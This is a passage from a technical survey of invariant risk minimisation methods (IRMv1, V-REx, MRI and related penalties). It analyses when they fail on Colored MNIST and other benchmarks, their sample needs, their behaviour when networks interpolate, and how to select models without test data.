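Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can fail even when IRM itself succeeds. Their example is a simplified Colored MNIST in which shape $x_1$, colour $x_2$ and label $y$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. Shape differs from the label in 10% of examples in every environment. Colour differs from the label in 20% of examples in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

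Consider predictions of the form $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with loss $\tfrac12(y-b_1x_1-b_2x_2)^2$. The correlation between shape and label is $a=0.8$. The correlation $c_e$ between colour and label is 0.6 and 0.5 in training and $-0.8$ in the test. The slope that IRMv1 penalises is

$$g_e=b_1^2+b_2^2+2ac_e\,b_1b_2-ab_1-c_e\,b_2 .$$

If the slope is zero in both training environments, so is the difference between the two slopes, which gives

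$$(c_1-c_2)\,b_2\,(2ab_1-1)=0 .$$

If $b_2=0$, the predictor ignores colour and $b_1$ is either 0 or 0.8. IRM selects the predictor with $b_1=0.8$. If $b_2\neq0$, then $b_1=1/(2a)=0.625$, and the slopes are zero at $b_2=\pm0.331$. With a very large penalty, IRMv1 selects whichever of these four solutions has the lowest training risk.

| Predictor | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Risk, training 1 | Risk, training 2 | Risk, test |
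|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| IRM | 0.800 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

IRMv1 gives colour *more* weight than ERM does and has a higher test risk. (The paper lists ERM's test risk as 0.28, but the predictor it gives has a risk of 0.304.)

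The penalty does not detect the problem because two errors cancel. When shape and colour agree on the positive label, the IRMv1 solution predicts 0.956, but the average label in the first environment is 0.946. When shape is positive and colour is negative, it predicts 0.294, but the average label is 0.385. The solution is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, so multiplying all its predictions by the same constant would not reduce its risk. The full IRM condition applies to each predicted value separately, so it would rule out this solution.

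Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help, because for any predictor the slope is a linear function of the rate at which colour is wrong. A slope that is zero at two rates is therefore zero at every rate. These environments are never in linear general position of degree 1, however many there are. IRMv1 still selects the bad solution as long as colour is wrong less than about 28% of the time in every training environment.

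All three trained predictors in this example have the same sign as shape, so each predicts the wrong class 10% of the time in every environment. IRMv1's predictions are wrong only in their confidence. The extra solutions exist only if shape is wrong less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST it is wrong 25% of the time, and there IRMv1 has the right solution. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the rates in this example, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, although the exact solution suggests it would do worse.

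V-REx does not fail here if its penalty is very large. The difference between the two training risks is

$$R_1-R_2=(c_1-c_2)\,b_2\,(ab_1-1),$$

so equal risks require $b_2=0$ or $b_1=1/a=1.25$. The lowest risk is 0.18 in the first case and 0.28 in the second, so V-REx ignores colour. This depends on shape being equally reliable in both environments, since V-REx can go wrong when noise differs between them.

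Kamath and colleagues also give an example where the full IRM problem has the wrong solution. Two features each have an invariant relation to the label. The first always has a risk of 0.47. The second has a risk of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment and lies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second feature because its training risk is lower. But the second feature's risk approaches 0.50 as $\theta$ nears $1/3$, which is no better than always predicting zero. V-REx can select the first feature instead, but only with a strong penalty. With training environments at $\theta=-0.1$ and $-0.05$, $\lambda$ must exceed about 1,300.

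### With finite data

Sampled data almost never satisfy invariance exactly, even when the underlying distributions do. Kamath and colleagues take three environments in which shape is wrong exactly 25% of the time, while colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Requiring zero slopes gives the shape predictor. They then change the rates slightly, as sampling would, so that shape is wrong in 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of cases. The only predictor that still meets the requirement is the one that always predicts zero. With a moderate $\lambda$, the IRMv1 solution barely changes, but as $\lambda$ grows, it jumps abruptly to zero. The penalty should therefore increase with the amount of data, and a penalty that is too large for the sample can remove the useful feature along with the spurious one.

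The number of examples IRM needs compared with ERM depends on the kind of shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version of IRM that minimises risk among predictors whose average squared slope is at most a small number $\epsilon$. The analysis assumes a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidate predictors, with losses at most $L$ and slopes on single examples at most $L'$.

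Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM have the same solution if the candidates include the right predictor. To get within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability $1-\delta$, sufficient numbers of examples are

$$\text{ERM: }\ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta},\qquad \text{IRM: }\ \max\Big\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal F|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta\Big\}.$$

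For a million candidates, $L=L'=1$, $\nu=\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, these sample sizes are about 14,000 and 14,600. IRM has no advantage here, but it needs only slightly more samples than ERM unless $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $\nu$.

The comparison changes if some inputs are effects of the label, or if a hidden variable influences both those inputs and the label. ERM then uses these inputs and does not reach the invariant predictor, even with infinite data. IRM gets within a distance proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the invariant predictor, using a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The proof relies on the linear general position condition with $r=1$, so it requires $2d$ environments for $d$ inputs, and on the order of $d^p$ if the label is a polynomial of degree $p$. It also assumes that no candidate predictor is close to zero, which rules out the collapse in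 Kamath's example.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the prediction on four versions of Colored MNIST, with up to 60,000 examples. ERM and IRM had similar errors in the covariate-shift version, where the label depends only on the digit, and colour matches it in most training images because of how they selected the images. IRM did better in the other three versions, where colour depended on the label, on the hidden variable that flipped the label, or on both. IRM's advantage was least useful when colour depended only on the hidden variable, because its error of 0.45 was only slightly better than guessing, compared with 0.70 for ERM.

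### Inferring environments from pooled data

All these results assume that the data is already divided into environments. Splitting a dataset at random doesn't help, because both halves have the same distribution and every feature looks invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance. If all the cows are in one environment and all the camels in another, for example, even the animal's shape has a different relation to the label in each.

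Without further assumptions or information, no method can learn invariant features by recovering the environments from pooled data, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN*. An example from *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) shows why. Suppose shape is wrong 20% of the time in two equally large environments, while colour is wrong 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other given the label. If colour were instead the invariant feature and the reliability of shape varied, the pooled data would have exactly the same distribution, so they cannot show which feature is invariant.

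Several methods nevertheless try to infer the populations from the data. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) divides the pooled data into inferred populations before learning an invariant predictor. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) alternates between grouping examples by how their inputs relate to their labels and learning the invariant predictor, but has no proof that the grouping converges.

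Such a method needs an assumption from outside the data to succeed. It could assume that ERM relies mainly on the spurious feature, so that ERM's mistakes show where that feature predicts the wrong label. In the original Colored MNIST, ERM relies on colour. Separating the images it classifies correctly from those it misclassifies produces one environment where colour is always right and another where it is always wrong, while shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. An invariance penalty would then select shape. In Kamath's example, however, ERM relies on shape, so the same procedure would make shape look spurious and colour invariant, and the penalty would select colour.

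Extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected, can also break the tie. Lin and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for their method to succeed with such information. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* argues that nobody can verify these conditions without further assumptions. It also reports that two methods for inferring environments in graph data, such as molecules, did worse than ERM when the pooled data were ambiguous in this way.

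### Which invariance to require

IRM requires the expected label given the features to be constant across environments. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) argue that this requirement is wrong for some causal structures. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, they instead require the distribution of the features given the label to be constant. If a hidden variable affects both the label and some of the label's effects, they require the overall distribution of the features to be constant.

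The distinction matters when the labels' frequencies change. Suppose 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a symptom, in every hospital. Where half the patients are sick, someone with the symptom is sick with probability 0.9. Where a tenth are sick, the probability is 0.5. IRM would reject the symptom, although the disease causes it in the same way everywhere. (Diagnosing everyone with the symptom as sick is wrong 10% of the time in both hospitals, so V-REx with the 0–1 loss would keep it.)

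Behnam and Wang's method measures how badly the learned features violate each of the three requirements and mostly enforces the one with the smallest violation. They prove that it identifies the right structure if there is enough data, the true structure is one of the three, and the environments vary enough to tell them apart. On simulated data where the label causes the features, it identified the right structure in 68% of runs with 500 examples and 95% with 5,000.

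Behnam and Wang classify Colored MNIST as a case where the label causes the features and conclude that IRM enforces the wrong invariance there. This seems to contradict Ahuja and colleagues, who prove that IRM can succeed when some features are effects of the label. I think Ahuja and colleagues are right about this dataset. The two labels are equally common in every environment, and shape satisfies all three requirements, so IRM's requirement does not exclude shape. Behnam and Wang cite a test accuracy of 21.3% for IRM and 27.2% for ERM, but the standard deviations across runs were 11 to 13 points. Their method reached 45.2%, which is also below chance.

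### What a practitioner can check

Behnam and Wang test an invariance by comparing its violation with the violations that arise by chance when the environment labels are shuffled. On PACS, a set of images in four styles, the smallest violation was larger than chance would explain for every choice of training styles, with p-values between 0.008 and 0.037. None of the three invariances held exactly for the learned features, so a theorem that assumes exact invariance would not apply to those features.

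Overlap between environments is also testable. If a classifier can tell almost perfectly which environment an input came from, the environments hardly overlap, and a model could follow a different rule in each. Equal difficulty is harder to check, because a high risk may come from noisy labels or from a poor model. Having several people label the same inputs would help separate the two, since their disagreement can be used to estimate the noise without relying on the model.

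In the theorems, the number of environments needed depends on the number of environmental features. Those features are hidden, so it is hard to know how many environments are enough. V-REx's theorems also assume that the inputs include all the causes of the label. This can't be checked from the training data, so judging it takes knowledge of the subject.

No test on the training data can establish that an invariance will continue to hold. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments that changes smoothly with one parameter. Over the first quarter of the parameter's range, shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, and only colour's reliability varies. Beyond that point, colour's reliability stays fixed and shape becomes steadily less reliable, until it is wrong almost all the time. Even with unlimited data from every environment in the first quarter, a learner would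 identify shape as the invariant feature, which is correct only for those environments.

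## How do the penalties behave when large networks are trained?

A large network can *interpolate* its training set, which means it fits every example, even mislabelled ones, with near-zero loss. The V-REx and IRMv1 penalties are then near zero too, whichever features the network uses.

### When every training loss is near zero

Two networks could both fit every training image in Colored MNIST. One follows colour and memorises the 15% of images with the wrong colour, while the other follows shape and memorises the 25% whose label disagrees with the shape. Both networks have almost no loss in either environment, so the risks are almost equal, the slopes are almost zero, and both penalties are close to zero for both networks. If the memorised images don't affect predictions for other images, the first network is wrong on 90% of the test images and the second on 25%.

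The penalties also shrink before the losses reach zero. If no environment's risk exceeds $\delta$, the variance of the risks is at most $\delta^2/4$. For IRMv1, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that every squared slope is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the total training risk and $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change with the dummy scale. Raising $\lambda$ only delays the problem. With risks of 0.001 and 0.002 and $\lambda=1000$, V-REx adds 0.00025 to a mean risk of 0.0015.

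The penalty could still matter if it steered training towards a better zero-loss solution. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that IRMv1 does not do this for linear classifiers with logistic loss. As a small added penalty on the size of the weights goes to zero, the IRMv1 and ERM solutions both approach the classifier with the largest *margin* on the pooled data, meaning the largest distance between its boundary and the nearest training example. When the weights are large, the examples nearest the boundary dominate both the loss and the slope, so moving the boundary away from them lowers both, whichever environment they come from. The proof covers exact minimisers, not the path of gradient descent.

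### What interpolating classifiers cannot learn

The main theorem of Wald and colleagues applies to any training method that interpolates, whatever penalty it uses. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is

$$x=y\,\mu_c+\theta\,y\,\mu_s+\text{noise}.$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the invariant signal, and $\mu_s$ is the spurious signal, at right angles to $\mu_c$. The value of $\theta$ depends on the environment. It could be 1 in the first training environment and 0.5 in the second, while in a test environment it can be anything from $-1$ to 1. The *robust error* is the highest error over this test range.

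The theorem shows that for some signal strengths and a large enough number of inputs, interpolation is easy, and a method that does not interpolate can bring the robust error as close to zero as desired. But if the two signals point in random directions, any linear classifier that separates the training data with more than a chosen margin, however small, has a robust error of at least 1/2. Each statement holds with probability at least 99%.

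The proof depends on how much weight a classifier gives each training example. Suppose the classifier is a weighted sum of the vectors $y_ix_i$, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the total weights on the two environments. Ignoring noise, the classifier's spurious part is proportional to $B_1+0.5B_2$, which vanishes only if $B_1=-0.5B_2$. One environment must therefore have negative total weight, just as V-REx can give an environment negative weight in its gradient. Interpolation prevents this because, when each example has very many inputs, the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, and the classifier can fit an example with a clear margin essentially only by giving it positive weight.

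A classifier could also point in a direction outside the span of the training examples. But the data contain no information about the signals there, and in high dimensions a guessed direction will almost certainly be nearly at right angles to them. The classifier $\mu_c$ is invariant and interpolates, but no method can identify it from the training data.

This result applies to linear classifiers under particular conditions, including a spurious signal stronger than the invariant one by some constant factor. It rules out a general guarantee for interpolating methods, even in a simple problem that other methods can solve, but it does not show that every interpolating network fails.

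### Keeping the penalty active

Wald and colleagues avoid interpolation by applying the penalty to a much smaller model. They train a separate classifier for each environment on half of its data. On the other half, they fit only the two weights that combine the classifiers, and require equal average predictions for positive examples in both environments. In the example above, this makes the first weight equal to minus half the second, which cancels the spurious signal. Two weights cannot fit all the held-out examples, so the constraint still has an effect.

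Simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other compared the two-stage method, which uses a V-REx penalty in its second stage, with IRMv1 and V-REx. With few inputs, both penalties improved robust accuracy over ERM. As the number of inputs grew, the models fitted the training data perfectly and their robust accuracy fell back towards that of ERM, with almost no difference between IRMv1 and ERM. The two-stage method kept its advantage.

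Held-out data may not be essential. In an experiment on the waterbirds images, Wald and colleagues used the whole training set in both stages and penalised the difference in false negative rates between backgrounds. The penalty stopped working in an ordinary linear model with 1,000 or more features, but in the two-stage model it reduced the difference by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

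Other remedies limit what the network can memorise. Sparse IRM removes some of the network's connections, and Bayesian IRM requires invariance across a distribution of plausible classifiers instead of one fitted classifier. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) varied the width of a network trained on Colored MNIST. Nearly every IRM method lost accuracy above the usual 390 units per layer. From 800 units upwards, sparse IRM, Bayesian IRM and the paper's own method, which averages separate classifiers for the environments, were the most resistant to this loss.

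Yoshida and Slavakis change the IRMv1 penalty. IRMv1 averages the slopes of the examples in an environment and then squares the result, whereas their penalty squares each example's slope before averaging. This penalty is linear in the data distribution, so they can extrapolate it as MM-REx extrapolates risk. Another version adds the variance of the penalty across environments, as V-REx does for risk. In a large network on Colored MNIST, the variance version raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. The original IRMv1 penalty fell almost to zero late in training, but the network trained with it had lower test accuracy, so a low training penalty is poor evidence of invariance.

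The new penalty doesn't help when the network fits every training example exactly, because each example's slope is then zero too. It also penalises correct predictors when labels are noisy. Suppose shape is $x=\pm1$ and agrees with the label $y=\pm1$ 75% of the time, and the model predicts $bx$ with loss $\tfrac12(y-bx)^2$. The correct value of $b$ is 0.5, where the IRMv1 penalty is zero but the average squared slope is 0.1875. In general, the average squared slope is $b^2(b^2-b+1)$, which is lowest at $b=0$, so a strong penalty makes the model less confident even when it uses only shape.

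### Do the penalties prevent memorisation?

Label noise can make a shortcut more attractive to a network that memorises. Qiao and Low study $n$ examples in which a spurious feature agrees with the true label in a fraction $\gamma$ of cases, and random noise then flips a fraction $\eta$ of the labels. A model that uses the stable feature has to memorise the $\eta n$ flipped examples. One that uses the spurious feature has to memorise

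$$(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,n$$

more than that. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, the stable feature saves ten memorised examples if there is no noise, but only five if $\eta=0.25$. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and memorising an example makes the weights larger. Noise therefore reduces the advantage of the stable feature, and ERM is more likely to settle on the shortcut if that feature needs smaller weights.

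A strong IRMv1 penalty can stop a network from starting to memorise. Qiao and Low treat a single example as if it were a whole environment and write its IRMv1 gradient as the ERM gradient times a coefficient. For an example with label 1, if $\phi$ is the logit and $p$ the predicted probability of that label, the coefficient is

$$1-2\lambda\,\phi\,(1-p)(1-\phi p).$$

At $\lambda=100$ this coefficient is negative for logits between about 0.01 and 1.26, or probabilities between 0.50 and 0.78. Training in that range pushes the logit towards zero. Above 1.26 the coefficient is positive again, so the penalty no longer stops the network from becoming more confident. The penalty can therefore prevent memorisation, but it does not undo it once it has happened. In a real environment the effect is less direct, because the slopes of different examples partly cancel.

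The experimental results are consistent with the first half of this prediction. Qiao and Low trained small networks for 20,000 steps on Colored MNIST with 25% of the labels flipped. IRM and V-REx largely avoided memorising the wrong labels, even though memorising all of them would have been a minimum of both objectives, while ERM and group DRO did memorise them. Group DRO had done much better than ERM after 5,000 steps, which suggests that early stopping would have helped it.

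This resistance did not consistently improve accuracy on real photographs with added label noise. Qiao and Low suggest that starting from a pretrained network reduces the need for a penalty, because training takes fewer steps and leaves less time to memorise. Even ERM memorised fewer wrong labels on the waterbirds images.

### When to switch the penalty on

The barrier that blocks memorisation can also block a useful feature. In the shape example above, IRMv1 minimises

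$$\tfrac12(1+b^2)-0.5\,b+\lambda\,b^2(b-0.5)^2 .$$

The correct predictor, $b=0.5$, has no penalty and the lowest risk, but for $\lambda>16$ there is also a local minimum near zero. At $\lambda=100$, this minimum is at $b=0.010$, and a peak at $b=0.240$ separates it from the correct predictor. Gradient descent with small steps from $b=0$ stops at $b=0.010$, so the model's output is almost constant. V-REx has no such barrier here because the two risks are equal at every $b$.

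A *warm-up* schedule avoids the barrier by training with little or no penalty at first and raising $\lambda$ later. But the model may learn the shortcut during the warm-up. In the earlier example with colour alone, gradient descent on the IRMv1 objective could not remove colour once ERM had reached $b=0.7$. If the warm-up is long enough for the network to memorise the data, both penalties end up near zero.

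The warm-up length and $\lambda$ therefore have to be chosen together. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) report in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRMv1 usually needed an exhaustive search over both to reach its best test accuracy on a modified Colored MNIST.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a conflict between objectives, since a change that lowers the mean risk often raises the penalty. A predictor is *Pareto optimal* if no other predictor improves one objective without worsening another. In the example by Kamath and colleagues where IRMv1 fails, the right predictor is not Pareto optimal. Another predictor also has zero slopes but a lower training risk, so the right one does not minimise the IRMv1 objective for any choice of $\lambda$.

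Adding the V-REx penalty as a third objective solves this problem. Only the wrong predictor has risks that differ between environments, so a V-REx weight above about 300 reverses the ranking of the two predictors. Chen and colleagues prove that the combination recovers the original IRM solution for every problem in this two-feature family.

A Pareto-optimal predictor may not minimise any weighted sum of the objectives. In the example with colour alone, the best $b$ under IRMv1 jumps from 0.685 to 0.015 at about $\lambda=50$. Values between 0.015 and roughly 0.117 are Pareto optimal, because they have a lower penalty than 0.685 and a lower risk than 0.015, but none of them is the best $b$ for any $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues therefore change the weights during training to balance the conflicting gradients. Training can then reach compromises that it cannot reach with a fixed $\lambda$, but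 the user still has to decide which one to aim for.

### How a shortcut shrinks

Wang and colleagues, whose formulas explained why the two penalties match in the colour example, also predict how a model's reliance on a shortcut changes as $\lambda$ grows. They adapt Landau's theory of phase transitions, which uses the lowest-order terms of a magnet's energy to predict when it loses its magnetisation. They replace the energy with the loss, and the magnetisation with the model's reliance on a feature.

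Let $b$ be the weight on one feature, $c_e$ the average product of feature and label in environment $e$, and $q_e$ the feature's mean square. With squared loss, the penalties before multiplication by $\lambda$ are

$$\text{V-REx: }\ \mathrm{Var}(c_e)\,b^2-\mathrm{Cov}(c_e,q_e)\,b^3+\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(q_e)\,b^4,$$

$$\text{IRMv1: }\ \overline{c_e^2}\,b^2-2\,\overline{c_eq_e}\,b^3+\overline{q_e^2}\,b^4,$$

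where a bar denotes the mean over environments. The V-REx formula assumes that a model predicting zero has the same risk in every environment.

Near $b=0$ the V-REx penalty grows only with $b^2$, so, as on Colored MNIST, it shrinks the shortcut without removing it at any finite $\lambda$. In the colour example, adding weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) of strength 0.2 in a two-layer linear model gives

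$$b=\frac{0.7-0.2}{1+0.02\,\lambda}.$$

This is 0.5 without V-REx, 0.25 at $\lambda=50$ and 0.024 at $\lambda=1000$. Weight decay, by contrast, can remove a weak feature completely, because $b$ is the product of a weight in each layer and the weight decay penalty is therefore proportional to the size of $b$. Some other invariance penalties, such as those that match the average features across environments, can also remove a shortcut at a finite strength.

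If a model that predicts zero has unequal risks across environments, V-REx gains a term proportional to $b$. This term discourages the shortcut if it is more useful in the lower-risk environment, but encourages it if it is more useful in the higher-risk one, because using the shortcut then brings the risks closer together.

IRMv1 behaves less predictably because its penalty rises, can fall and then rises again as $b$ grows. This shape causes the abrupt drop in the colour example, and Wang and colleagues predict that reliance on a shortcut may also change non-monotonically as $\lambda$ increases. The leading terms also show why IRMv1 needs a warm-up more than V-REx does. Near zero, V-REx penalises a feature according to how much $c_e$ varies, so it does not penalise a stable feature. IRMv1 penalises a feature according to the average of $c_e^2$, so it initially penalises a stable feature as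 strongly as an equally predictive shortcut.

To test these predictions, Wang and colleagues simulated four training environments with one stable feature, one shortcut and four noise inputs. The shortcut's relation to the label varied between the training environments and reversed in the test environments. They trained a two-layer linear model and small ReLU networks at many penalty strengths, with five random seeds each, and measured how strongly the output responded to each feature. As the penalty grew stronger, V-REx gradually reduced the response to the shortcut, while responses under IRM changed non-monotonically. The ReLU networks showed the same qualitative patterns, but the changes occurred at different penalty strengths. These networks had at most three hidden layers of 32 units, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

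### Sampling noise and batch size

In the linear model, penalties damaged the stable feature earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. Even a stable feature's estimated relation to the label varies between environments by chance. Here, the expected variance of the estimated $c_e$ for the stable feature is about 0.003 with 256 examples and 0.0001 with 8,192, while the true variance of $c_e$ for the shortcut is 0.09. With a small sample, a penalty strong enough to remove nearly all of the shortcut can therefore also suppress the stable feature.

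An experiment with handwritten digits shows a similar effect. Wang and colleagues added a bright mark in the corner as the shortcut and measured test performance by AUC. This is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When all four environments contained the same digit images and the same flipped labels, V-REx reached an AUC of 0.735 at $\lambda=30{,}000$, compared with 0.215 for ERM. When the environments contained different images, it reached 0.545 at $\lambda=1{,}000$, with more variation between runs. Each environment in the second version also had a quarter as many images, so the experiment does not separate the effect of using different images from the effect of having fewer.

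Training on small batches adds more noise. With two environments and $N$ examples from each in a batch, the expected V-REx penalty is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)+\frac{s^2}{2N},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of individual losses within an environment, assumed equal in both. V-REx therefore also penalises the variance of individual losses, the quantity in Maurer and Pontil's bound, although the batch size determines how strongly.

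A constant prediction of probability 1/2 avoids this extra penalty, because its cross-entropy is the same on every example. In Colored MNIST, the best shape predictor gives its chosen label a probability of 0.75. If $\lambda$ is ten times the number of images per environment in a batch (for example, $\lambda=2{,}560$ with 256 images), the extra penalty lowers the best probability to 0.53. The predicted labels stay the same, but the output is close to constant.

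IRMv1 has the same problem if it squares a slope estimated from one batch. For the shape predictor with 30 images per environment, the extra term is about 0.0075, as large as the true penalty on a colour predictor trained with ERM. The two-batch estimate of Arjovsky and colleagues removes this term on average, but individual estimates are noisy and can be negative. V-REx could use the same correction by multiplying the difference in risk on one pair of batches by the difference on another pair.

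Small batches can nevertheless improve the final model. Earlier IRM experiments on Colored MNIST used all 50,000 training images at every step. Zhang and colleagues switched to batches of 1,024 and tested the models in 19 environments, where colour was wrong for between 5% and 95% of the images. Average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.3% for IRMv1 and from 67.4% to 68.4% for V-REx. The accuracy gap between the best and worst environments fell from 3.4 to 2.0 points for IRMv1 and from 3.8 to 1.7 for V-REx. Small batches also did better than three techniques designed to improve large-batch training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to randomness in the updates, which helps training escape poor local minima.

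The experiments used 19 test environments because a single one can give a misleading ranking of methods. In the usual test environment, where colour predicts the wrong label 90% of the time, the IRM Game method did better than IRMv1. When colour was wrong less than 40% of the time, IRMv1 did better. A model that still relies slightly on colour in the reverse direction gains accuracy in the usual test environment, so a high score there does not by itself show that the model ignores colour.

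## Do the penalties reduce the gap in experiments?

On datasets built around a known shortcut, IRM and V-REx can remove nearly all of the gap between training and test accuracy. On natural data they rarely beat ERM, and V-REx has sometimes done much worse. Many studies give only test scores, so we can't compute a gap from them. When a study gives both scores, a smaller gap may only mean that the penalty lowered the training score.

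### Colored MNIST and other constructed tasks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* compares the methods on Colored MNIST, where colour usually matches the label in training and usually contradicts it in the test environment. The gap is in percentage points.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% | 66.6 |
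| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% | 6.3 |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% | 3.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% | 2.8 |
| Model trained on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% | 0.5 |

V-REx's gap was 67.5 points smaller than ERM's. Lower training accuracy accounts for 15.9 of those points and higher test accuracy for 51.6, so most of the reduction is a real improvement. A rule based on shape alone can score at most 75%. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% in training, so ERM and group DRO must also have memorised some images.

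These results depend on tuning with the test environment. Krueger and colleagues kept the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM and replaced only the penalty. Those settings had been chosen using test accuracy. The table therefore shows that good settings exist, but a user without test data might not find them.

A small gap can also be misleading here. In the covariate-shift versions of Colored MNIST, where V-REx beat IRM, Krueger and his co-authors counted a run as successful only if it beat chance and had higher training than test accuracy. A run with higher test accuracy has a negative gap, but it has usually learned to predict the opposite of what colour suggests. V-REx produced more of these runs than IRM when the training environments were nearly balanced.

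V-REx also did poorly under unequal label noise in simulated linear data with scrambled inputs. In one task, the mean squared error of the learned causal weights was 7.76 for V-REx and 0.04 for IRM. These simulations measured errors in the weights rather than predictive performance, so they don't show the size of the generalisation gap.

The paper also tests V-REx on simulated robots, which learn by trial and error to walk or to spin an object. The robot observes its own state with added noise, plus a noise-free copy of one or two state variables, multiplied by 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 3 at test. The copy helps the robot predict its rewards in training, but its scale is unreliable. V-REx earned higher test rewards than ERM and IRM on the two tasks, averaged over ten runs. Krueger and his co-authors chose the penalty strength on a third task, balancing a pole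 on a cart, so this comparison is cleaner than that on Colored MNIST. However, the setup suits V-REx, because the scale at test continues the trend from the training environments.

### Closing the gap by ignoring the input

IRMv1 can close the gap by making the model useless. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) created images by adding a coarse wave pattern ("shape") to a fine one ("texture"). Each image's label is an angle. In every environment, the shape has that angle in 75% of images and a random angle in the rest. The texture has the label's angle in all images of the first training environment and 80% of the second, but a random angle in the test environment.

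The model predicts a point, and the correct point lies in the label's direction on a circle of radius 1. The loss is the squared distance between the two, so a model that always predicts the centre of the circle has a risk of 1. The last row of the table is for a model trained on data where texture carried no information.

| Method | Training risk | Test risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.16 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
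| IRMv1, fixed penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |

With a fixed penalty weight of 10,000, IRMv1 had no gap because the model ignored the image. Its test risk was more than twice the ideal risk but still lower than ERM's, because relying on texture is worse than ignoring the image when texture becomes random.

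The *augmented Lagrangian* method avoids such a large weight. It adds a second term that grows while the slopes are nonzero, so a penalty weight of about 10 is enough. This prevented the collapse, but the model still used texture. In the linear version of the problem, a predictor that combines shape and texture satisfies IRMv1's condition and has a training risk of 0.29, compared with 0.44 for shape alone. Kamath and colleagues had found the same flaw in their two-feature example.

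IRM requires the average label to be the same in every environment for a given prediction. Huh and Baidya's alternative, MRI, requires the average prediction to be the same for a given label. MRI-v1 simplifies this by requiring the average product of prediction and label to be the same in every environment. It nearly matched the ideal risk in both training and testing, so an invariance penalty doesn't have to make the model useless. However, the method assumes that each label is equally frequent in every environment.

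A model can also have no gap in risk but a large one in accuracy. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 with the fixed penalty had a cross-entropy of 0.69 in both training and testing, the same as a model that always predicts 50%, so its risk gap was zero. But its accuracy was 73% in training and 23% in testing, averaged over ten runs that varied a lot. Its predictions were so close to 50% that they hardly affected the risk, but they still leaned towards the label associated with the colour in training.

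The reverse happened on a version of Colored MNIST in which shape predicts the wrong label only 10% of the time. IRMv1 with the augmented Lagrangian was 93% accurate in training and 91% at test, but its risk rose from 0.17 to 0.47. This is probably because the model nearly always predicted the label from shape when shape and colour conflicted, but was more confident when they agreed. Huh and Baidya conclude that accuracy alone can be a poor measure of invariance.

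### Choosing a model without test data

A user of IRM or V-REx has to choose the penalty strength, the length of the warm-up and the usual settings for training a network. The obvious method, keeping the combination with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, fails on Colored MNIST. A model that uses colour is right on 85% of those images, compared with 75% for a model that uses shape. The user will therefore discard a shape model even if some settings produce one, and more validation images only make this more certain.

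Another way to select a model is to hold out each training environment in turn. This also fails with the two training environments of Colored MNIST, because colour is right 80% or 90% of the time in the held-out environment and so still predicts the label better than shape does. The V-REx penalty also has no effect in this setup, because only one environment is left for training and the variance of a single risk is zero. The user would choose a model that relies on shape only if the validation data came from an environment where the colour cue is weaker or reversed.

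Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built their test suite, DomainBed, to make these choices explicit. Every method gets the same network and the same number of random hyperparameter settings, and each environment is used in turn as the test environment. The suite has three selection rules, which compare models on validation data from the training environments, on training environments held out one at a time, or on validation data from the test environment. The problem assumes that test-environment data is unavailable, so the last rule only shows what a method could achieve with ideal tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method reliably outperformed ERM.

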